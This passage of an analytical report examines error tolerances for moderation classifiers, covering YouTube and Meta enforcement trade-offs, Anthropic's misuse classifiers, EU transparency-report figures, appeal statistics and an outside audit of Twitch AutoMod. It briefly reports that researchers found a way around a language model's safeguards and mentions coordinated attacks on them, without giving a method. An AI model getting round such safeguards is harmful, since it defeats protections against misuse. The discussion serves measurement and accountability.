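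A check on the comments that the classifier passed can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose the classifier passes 980,000 of a million comments and flags the other 20,000, of which 1,000 are hateful. Moderators read 3,000 of the passed comments and find no hate. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the passed comments could be hateful. That is 980 comments, so the classifier might be missing almost half of the hateful comments.

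These calculations assume correct labels. If 1% of the test comments labeled "acceptable" actually break the rules, and the classifier flags those, it will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1% even if it makes no false alarms. A second person should check every apparent error before the team counts it. The calculations also assume independent comments, so 300 comments by ten people provide less evidence than 300 comments by 300 people.

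Repeated testing weakens the evidence. A classifier whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a team tests five such versions on fresh samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The team should choose a version on one set of data, test only that version on another, and report how many versions it tried.

### YouTube accepts more wrongful removals

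In 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers at home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the two options this left. The company could remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up, or it could let its automated systems remove more videos, knowing that some would break no rule. It chose the second, and deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

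YouTube's total video removals rose from 5.6 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Creators appealed less than 3% of removals, and the share of appeals that YouTube upheld rose from 25% to 50%, so it restored at most about 170,000 videos. The number of wrongful removals was probably higher, because some weren't appealed. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views. Some of their owners may not have bothered to appeal.

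YouTube also reduced the harm from each false alarm. It mostly stopped giving strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, and it put more staff on appeals. YouTube gave a reason for the decision, applied it to particular kinds of content and made it in response to a temporary shortage. But it set no upper limit on the false-alarm rate, so nobody could have told when the policy had gone too far.

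### Meta accepts a greater risk of misses

In January 2025, Meta began to rely more on user reports to find less severe violations, while its automated systems kept searching for illegal and severe ones. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. The company switched off systems that made too many errors, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

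By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to reduce mistakes. Meta again linked a rise in graphic content on Facebook to that effort in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), and had by then taken steps to limit the increase. These changes are small in percentage points, but a rise from 0.065%, the midpoint of the earlier range, to 0.09% is an increase of more than a third.

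SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, objects that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. Meta's removal figures lend this some support. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025), Meta took down 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. A system that removes 54% fewer posts at the same precision also makes 54% fewer wrongful removals, even if it is no better at distinguishing hate from other speech.

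Precision seems to have improved a little. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. The figures cover different places and periods, so they can't show how much of the fall in mistakes came from better decisions.

Meta changed its hate speech rules at the same time, so a post that the new rules allow no longer counts as a miss when it stays up. FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed both the looser rules and the limits on automated flagging. EFF, a digital rights group, strongly condemned the changes that allowed more anti-LGBTQ+ speech, but accepted that reforms to enforcement could promote free expression and protect marginalised users. EFF was right to distinguish the rules from their enforcement, because a company can raise a threshold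 without permitting anything new. A company that changes both should report the effects of each separately.

Meta explained why it wanted fewer mistakes, but it didn't say how many extra misses it would accept in return. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, complained in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that Meta had not adequately explained the changes, and estimated that proactive enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas. The complaint is stronger than the estimate, which was a warning about what might happen. Meta's later prevalence figures show smaller changes than the estimate might suggest.

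Error rates also need monitoring once a limit is in place. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that a bug had more than doubled its false positives very briefly during the previous quarter. A quarterly average can hide a short spike in errors, so a limit should be defined over a specific period.

### Anthropic makes a false alarm less costly

Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screen requests for possible misuse. When the classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic tells users when this happens and considers the substitution a far better experience than a refusal. The company acknowledged that the safeguards were overly broad and said they affected less than 5% of sessions.

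Changing the action this way also changes the appropriate threshold. Suppose refusing a harmless request does one unit of harm and a miss does 20. The classifier should then block a request when the chance of misuse is above about 5%. If a weaker answer does the user only 0.2 units of harm, the threshold falls to about 1%. This assumes the weaker model gives a malicious user little help, which was also part of Anthropic's reasoning.

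The 5% figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. It is also an average over all users, so a biologist may trigger the safeguards many times a day even though a programmer who never asks about biology may not notice them. If one session in 1,000 involved misuse and the classifiers flagged 5% of sessions, at least 98% of the flagged sessions would be harmless.

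Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, an approach it calls a *safety margin* (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It applied the same reasoning to biology and at first blocked almost every biology query. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic did this because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests but gave no miss rate, so readers can't tell how much, if at all, the change reduced safety.

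At launch, Anthropic restricted requests about developing advanced language models in ways that users couldn't see. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that hidden safeguards could be narrower and produce very few false positives, whereas visible ones have to be more robust because people can probe them. After complaints, Anthropic made the safeguards visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". It also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as a result of refining the classifiers. The company thus accepted more false alarms so that users would know about them. This is a good argument against judging a tolerance by its error rates alone, since users who can't see an error can't rephrase the request, complain or go elsewhere.

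A false alarm can also cost the user money. As of September 2026, Anthropic (2026) charged for some requests that its classifiers blocked before the model answered, in the categories where false positives were rarest. It did this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Such a charge makes each false alarm worse for the user, so a team that adds one should check whether its existing limit on false alarms is still acceptable.

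### What documents and rules ask for

Developers can record parts of this judgement in several standard documents. A *model card* is a short account of how developers trained and tested a model and what they intend it for. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in a 2019 paper, and their format includes an entry for decision thresholds, where developers state which thresholds they used and why. However, a model card describes a model, and two customers may use the same model for different actions.

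*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes a separate card for each risk. The card describes the risk, gives evidence that it causes harm, pairs the people affected with the kind of harm they may suffer, and lists the conditions needed for the harm to occur. The cards are designed for text that language models generate, but the format suits classifiers too. The news site could write one for wrongful removal, with the author as the person affected and a slow appeal as one of the conditions. The team would have to add an error limit, because the cards don't include one.

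In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines *risk tolerance* as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and asks organisations to determine and document theirs. The framework is voluntary and prescribes no level of tolerance. Its definition fits moderation awkwardly, because most of the risk falls on people outside the organisation.

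Regulators have also been reluctant to set numerical error limits. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, must consider accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias before it adds *proactive technology*, which searches for harmful content without waiting for a report, to its codes of practice. Its draft guidance described the trade-off between false positives and false negatives. An article on this approach from SCL, a British society for technology law, is titled *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures: Principles-Based or Vague?* In the final decisions of 16 November 2026, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain services use technology that can detect image-based child sexual abuse material. This measure concerns images, so it sets no error limit for written comments.

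Ofcom is also preparing for a separate power to require the use of accredited technology against terrorism and child sexual abuse content. In December 2024, it proposed judging the technology's accuracy through an audit of technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability, possibly followed by independent performance tests. Its May 2026 advice backed the audit but rejected mandatory independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Ofcom says the Secretary of State must approve and publish the standards before anyone can accredit a product.

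An audit can show that a developer measured its errors sensibly, and an independent test can show whether someone else gets the same result. FIPR (2026), a British think tank on information policy, urged Ofcom not to leave self-assessment to industry alone and asked for regular independent audits of whether the criteria themselves were accurate and fair. FIPR has a good case for outside checks because error rates vary so much with the test data, although an outside test on the wrong data would be no better than a developer's.

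The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition mostly do not cover sentiment analysis, because the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give sentiment analysis of written text as an example outside the ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools. A call centre that scores transcripts for sentiment is therefore not using an emotion recognition system, but it would be if it inferred its employees' emotions from their tone of voice.

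A text classifier can still fall under other parts of the Act. The Act lists systems for filtering job applicants or evaluating workers as high-risk, whatever kind of data they use. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a company that uses a sentiment score to help reject applicants will have to meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure, so the company will have to choose and defend one.

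### Who may decide

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that moderation at the scale of a large platform will always involve mistakes. She thought the useful questions were what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. YouTube faced this choice in 2020. Her argument weakens the common defence that a platform merely applies its rules, because two platforms with the same rules but different thresholds will differ in whom they silence and whom they expose to harmful content.

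People who put individual rights first can object that a good balance overall doesn't justify a wrong to one person. SCL's article makes a similar point about Ofcom: even a few false positives may interfere disproportionately with free expression, however worthy the aim. The objection is strongest when a government requires the classifier, since the state is then partly responsible for removing lawful speech. An error rate must still be chosen, because a false-alarm limit close to zero lets more abuse through, but the objection is a reason to rule out some trade-offs before calculating an expected cost.

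Another reply is that a platform may be able to reduce both kinds of error. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes AI systems that caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The choice Douek describes is unavoidable for a given classifier and a given number of moderators, but a company also chooses how much to spend on classifiers and moderators. A platform that presents a high error rate as an unavoidable result of scale should show what a better classifier or more reviewers would have cost.

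Neither reply settles who should choose the error rate. Developers have the data and can act quickly, as Anthropic did when it reversed its hidden safeguards within days. But they also benefit from a fast launch or a smaller moderation budget, while other people bear many of the errors. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, propose that ethicists set the thresholds a system must pass, in consultation with other experts and advocates for the people affected. A separate team or an outside auditor could then build the tests. Tan and colleagues expect a regulator to set minimum standards for an industry and a company to set stricter ones for itself.

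Tan and colleagues also recommend expressing the limit as the gap between average and worst-case performance. This would expose a classifier that works badly for one dialect, but a developer could also close the gap by making the classifier worse for everyone else. If accuracy is 98% on average and 90% for the worst-served group, lowering the average to 94% halves the gap without improving accuracy for any group. A team should also set an absolute limit for the worst-served group.

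Regulators can act for people who have no influence over a company, but they can also change how many errors a company tolerates without setting a specific limit. In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's account of its talks with the government includes no figure for how many extra false alarms would be acceptable. The false alarms affected programmers, and as far as that account shows, nobody represented them in the decision.

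Affected groups sometimes want a different error tolerance from the one developers would expect. Data Culture Group's *Beyond Accuracy* describes a classifier that finds news articles for Pregnancy Justice, an American organisation that tracks criminal cases against pregnant people. About two in five of the articles it returned were irrelevant, and the developers proposed a higher threshold. The organisation's staff asked to keep the false alarms because articles on related policies and court cases helped them understand the wider situation.

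That decision was easy to justify because both kinds of error affected the staff themselves, as they would someone setting her own spam filter. On a platform, wrongly removed comments affect commenters and missed abuse affects its targets, so neither group should set both limits alone. The news site could ask each group how the errors affect it, let the editor set the limits, and publish the reasons. An outside body could then reject the limits if the reasons don't support them, or if the test was too small to show that the classifier meets them.

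## Whether published error figures let outsiders check a tolerance

An outside body can reject a platform's error limit only if it knows how often the platform's classifier is wrong. Since February 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required online services to publish reports on their moderation. Under Article 15(1)(e), a service that moderates automatically must describe its systems, their purposes and any safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and break the indicators down by official EU language.

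Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that this wording lets a platform pick the metric and test data that make it look best. They built a filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. It was almost 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments.

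### What the template asks for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since settled which metrics platforms must report. Its template requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each classifier. In text fields, they must explain how they calculated the figures and give a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views. The largest platforms first used the template for the second half of 2025, in reports due in early 2026.

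The template doesn't specify which items to test, how many, or who should label them. It also calls for recall "for automatically removed content", which makes no sense if taken literally. Recall depends on the violating items a classifier left up, and a set of removed items contains none. On that set, recall would always be 100% and accuracy would equal precision, so each platform has to decide what to count as a miss.

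The template also has no field for the highest error rate that a platform considers acceptable, so an outsider who wants to check that tolerance may have to guess it first.

### The figures for late 2025

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first harmonised reports from the EU's eight largest social media platforms. The table gives the overall figures. Its last column, derived from the other three, shows what share of the tested items must have been violating if the platform calculated all three figures on the same items.

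| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
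| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

At TikTok's recall of 93.8%, 938 out of 1,000 violating items are caught and 62 are missed. At its precision of 97.6%, those 938 come with about 23 false alarms, which makes about 85 errors in total. If accuracy is 91.8%, the 85 errors are 8.2% of everything tested, so the test had about 1,037 items, of which 1,000 were violating. A random sample of TikTok posts would not contain such a high share of violations.

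The trade-press article *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, from Mobile Marketing Reads, reports that TikTok's software acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those automated decisions later proved correct. The 97.6% is therefore a precision figure, though its value depends on who checked the decisions and how TikTok chose which ones to check. The 93.8% matches TikTok's reported recall, which suggests that TikTok measured recall only against violating content it had found. If so, a hateful video that nobody found would not count as a miss.

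Facebook's figures fit a sample in which violating content is rare, as it is on the platform. Its systems caught only about half of that content, yet its accuracy rounds to 100%. If a regulator allowed at most 3% of removals to be wrong and at most 20% of violating content to be missed, TikTok's published figures would meet both limits and Facebook's would meet neither. But Facebook may have measured recall on a much harder test, so the comparison doesn't show that it misses more violating content than TikTok.

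YouTube's recall for users' content is harder to interpret. At face value, it means that YouTube's systems caught only three of every 2,000 violating items, and a system that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate. Perhaps YouTube counted an item as caught only if no person was involved in removing it.

Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These figures can't all describe the same items, because that precision and recall would make accuracy at least about 90%. They may be averages over different systems or samples. Snapchat's owner, Snap, replaced the report a month later with its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), so the figures may also have changed.

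Even one company's figures can differ widely. In its integrity report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta put precision on Instagram above 87%, which means up to 13 in every 100 actions could be mistakes. Its EU report for the second half of that year implies three mistakes in every 100. The EU figure covers only automated systems, which may explain some of the gap.

### Checking the reports against the public database

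Platforms must also send the Commission a *statement of reasons* for each restriction they impose, and the Commission publishes these in a database. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' reports. Facebook's totals for actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules were close, at 184 million in the database and 172 million in its report. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on users' content, but the database had fewer than 200,000. Snapchat reported 20 million, but the database had 700,000.

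Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, which the researchers consider implausible because almost all the decisions were made on the day of the post. Outsiders can't check an error rate for automated decisions without knowing which decisions were automated.

The breakdown by language was also patchy. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. The study contradicts itself about LinkedIn. A figure for Belgium mixes posts in Dutch, French and German, so it could hide a classifier that works badly in one of them.

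Even if the reports and the database matched perfectly, the decisions could still be wrong. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, propose automating the comparison, but note that platforms supply both sets of records, so the comparison tests only whether the two agree. The statements also don't include the posts, so nobody can relabel them. For that, Tessa and colleagues suggest using Article 40 of the Act, which lets approved researchers request platforms' internal data, though they describe platforms' responses to such requests as typically slow and vague.

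### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Appeals seem to avoid these problems because a person affected by the decision has challenged it. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

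Neither percentage is an error rate, because people choose whether to appeal. Someone who knows a removal was wrong has more reason to appeal than someone who posted a threat, which would push the reversal rate above the error rate. But many people with a good case never appeal, because they don't know how or don't think it's worth it. Users can also complain when a platform ignores their report of illegal content, so some reversals may correct misses instead of false alarms.

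Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 items, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 6,000 items. The reversal rate is 30%. If each restoration corrected a mistake, at least 0.6% of removals were wrong. Even if the platform was right to reject the other 14,000 appeals, the error rate could be as high as 98.6%, because nobody has checked the 980,000 removals that users didn't appeal. If 1% of those were wrong, the overall error rate would be about 1.6%, and if 20% were wrong, it would be about 20%.

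The platform could publish its appeal figures for ten years without narrowing this range, but a fairly small random sample of removals that nobody had appealed would narrow it. If reviewers checked 3,000 of these and found 150 mistakes, the estimated overall error rate would be about 5.5%, with a 95% interval from 4.7% to 6.3%.

### Counts, quality and ambiguous cases

Changes in appeal figures can still be a warning sign. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy cites Meta's figures on adult nudity from late 2024, when enforcement actions roughly doubled in one quarter to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy concludes that Meta wrongly removed more content than before. That is probably right, but the extra removals could explain most of the rise in successful appeals without any fall in precision.

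Davy, a former data scientist at the design company Canva, argues that the Act mostly collects the wrong kind of figure. Counts of removals, complaints and appeals measure how busy a platform was, not how well it moderated. Measuring that takes precision, recall and prevalence, which require people to judge whether individual decisions were right. He traces the choice of figures to the Commission's 2020 consultation, which asked companies what they already published voluntarily. The answer options closely resemble the list of figures the Act now requires.

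The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) unintentionally supports him. It gives comparing the volume of moderation decisions across platforms as an example of what the new reports make easy.

Davy acknowledges Article 15(1)(e) as an exception but considers the figures published under it essentially meaningless. That goes a little too far now that the template has rows for precision and recall and a text field for exposure. Facebook's recall of 52%, for instance, is informative and unflattering. Meta also publishes a precision estimate for its enforcement as a whole, though an overall figure can't show whether its decisions about nudity got worse. Davy's criticism still holds for how platforms measure these figures, since they can fill in the same row with figures that measure different things. It also holds for decisions by human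 moderators, which Article 15(1)(e) doesn't cover.

In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision and recall, and its main objection was that ambiguous cases would complicate such metrics. Such cases do complicate the metrics, as disagreements among annotators of hate speech show, but a platform can report the ambiguity instead of withholding the figure. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 removals and agree that 850 were right and 50 were wrong, but split over the other 100. Precision is then between 85% and 95%, so between 5% and 15% of the removals were wrongful. A regulator could tell that the platform had broken a 3% limit on wrongful removals, but not whether it had met a 10% limit. Davy also points out that Facebook already used such metrics internally, which weakens its objection.

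### Estimating what a platform missed

Precision is easy to estimate by checking a random sample of removals. Estimating recall requires looking for violating items among everything the platform left up, where they may be very rare. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating the share of violating items to within a fifth of its true value takes labeling about 9,500 randomly chosen items if that share is 1%, and about 96,000 if it is 0.1%.

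They recommend *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the items into groups and sampling each group separately. Suppose a platform has correctly removed 20,000 hateful comments and left a million comments up. A second classifier scores that million and sorts them into 900,000 with low scores, 80,000 with middling scores and 20,000 with high scores. People label 1,000 comments from each group and find 2, 50 and 300 hateful ones. Scaling these up to the size of each group gives

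1,800 + 4,000 + 6,000 = 11,800 misses.

Recall is therefore 20,000/31,800, or about 63%, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 69%. A simple random sample would need about 5,800 labels to be as precise as these 3,000. The platform uses the second classifier only to choose which comments people label, so a poor one makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The platform could save more labels by first labelling a few comments in each group, then concentrating on groups that are large or contain a substantial mix of hateful and acceptable comments.

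Wei and colleagues tried the method on Reddit, where anyone can read the comments. Using data from December 2022, they estimated what share of personal attacks moderators had removed from six subreddits, or discussion forums. The share was 9.9% on r/politics, 83.6% on r/legaladvice, and between 13% and 41% on the other four. Stratified sampling needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling would have.

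These figures are upper limits, because the researchers couldn't read the removed comments and counted every one as a personal attack. r/legaladvice also removes many comments for being off topic. If only one in ten of its removed comments was an attack, its recall would be about a third. The researchers couldn't tell automated removals from human ones, so the figures don't measure what Article 15(1)(e) covers.

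The published margins of error look too small as well. The researchers labelled 400 comments per subreddit, and the r/legaladvice estimate corresponds to only about six attacks. Their 95% interval for recall on r/legaladvice runs from 81% to 86%, but 70% to 93% would be more realistic for so few attacks. A platform could still use the method with far more labels and full access to the content it removed.

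The choice of items matters as much as the sampling. Wei and colleagues note that a platform could measure recall over all visible content or only over content that users had reported. By the second measure, a platform could score well while missing most of the violating content that nobody reported. They suggest requiring platforms to publish their counts of true and false positives and negatives, from which readers can calculate any metric. With those counts, readers would not have to infer what TikTok had tested from three percentages.

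### Testing a classifier from outside

Outsiders can sometimes measure errors without relying on a platform's figures. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, researchers used a bot to post more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets in private Twitch streams, so that no other user would see the abuse. A second bot recorded which messages appeared in the chat, and a third received notice of the ones that Twitch's AutoMod filter caught.

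With its hate filters at their strictest setting, AutoMod missed 78% of the hateful messages. The miss rate ranged from 59% on a dataset written to fool classifiers to 94% on one of implicit hate. When the researchers replaced the ordinary names of groups with slurs in 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed, AutoMod caught all of them.

AutoMod blocked 16% of the harmless messages overall. A separate test used educational or supportive sentences that GPT-4o wrote around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. This is good evidence that AutoMod fails to follow Twitch's own policy, which allows such words when the intent is clearly empowering, but it doesn't show how often AutoMod blocks harmless messages in an ordinary chat.

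Unlike with a platform's report, other researchers can inspect the messages in an audit like this and dispute the labels. But the messages aren't a sample of what people post on Twitch, so the audit can't show what share of AutoMod's real interventions are mistakes. It could show whether AutoMod meets a limit set for that particular test, such as missing no more than 30% of a public collection of implicit hate.

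Few platforms allow such tests. The researchers surveyed 43 and found that only Reddit and Twitch had both a private space for testing and suitable moderation tools. Even on Twitch they had to create 30 developer accounts, because the platform kept banning their bots. A regulator could remove this obstacle by requiring large platforms to give auditors a private test channel.

### How much harm the counted errors do

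Published error rates give every mistake the same weight. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, including videos, livestreams, adverts, product listings and comments. If software made 93.8% of those removals and 2.4% of its decisions were wrong, about 2.5 million removals were mistakes. Some of those mistakes will have removed a two-word comment, while others may have removed a shop listing that the seller depended on for income.

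Adding comments could also have changed the precision figure without any change in how TikTok treats videos. TikTok (2025) reported only about 27.8 million removals for the first half of the year. Suppose 84 million of the 112 million removals were comments, and that 99.5% of those were correct but only 92% of the other 28 million were (these rates are invented). Overall precision would still be 97.6%, although 8% of the removals of videos, adverts and listings would be mistakes.

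The template does collect some information about consequences. Platforms must count removals, demotions, account suspensions and stopped payments separately. The template also has separate rows for complaints about removals, suspensions and lost income, and fields for how many decisions the platform reversed and the median time it took. A reader could use these to see whether people wait longer to recover an account than a comment. But the time is measured from the user's complaint, so it leaves out any time before that.

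For misses, platforms must estimate, where applicable, how many views violating content gets before they act on it. They can measure this only for content they eventually act on, so the estimate omits violations they never found, which may be the worst misses.

The Twitch audit has a similar limit. AutoMod shows the messages it catches to a channel's moderators, so a message caught by mistake might be briefly delayed on a busy channel but lost on one where nobody is checking. The researchers counted both as blocked. They also used private streams, so no audience saw the hateful messages that got through.

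None of these sources followed the people affected by moderation errors, so there is still little evidence of how much harm the errors do. A platform could gather more by asking users whose appeals succeed what harm the mistake did them, and asking people who report abuse what happened before the platform removed it.
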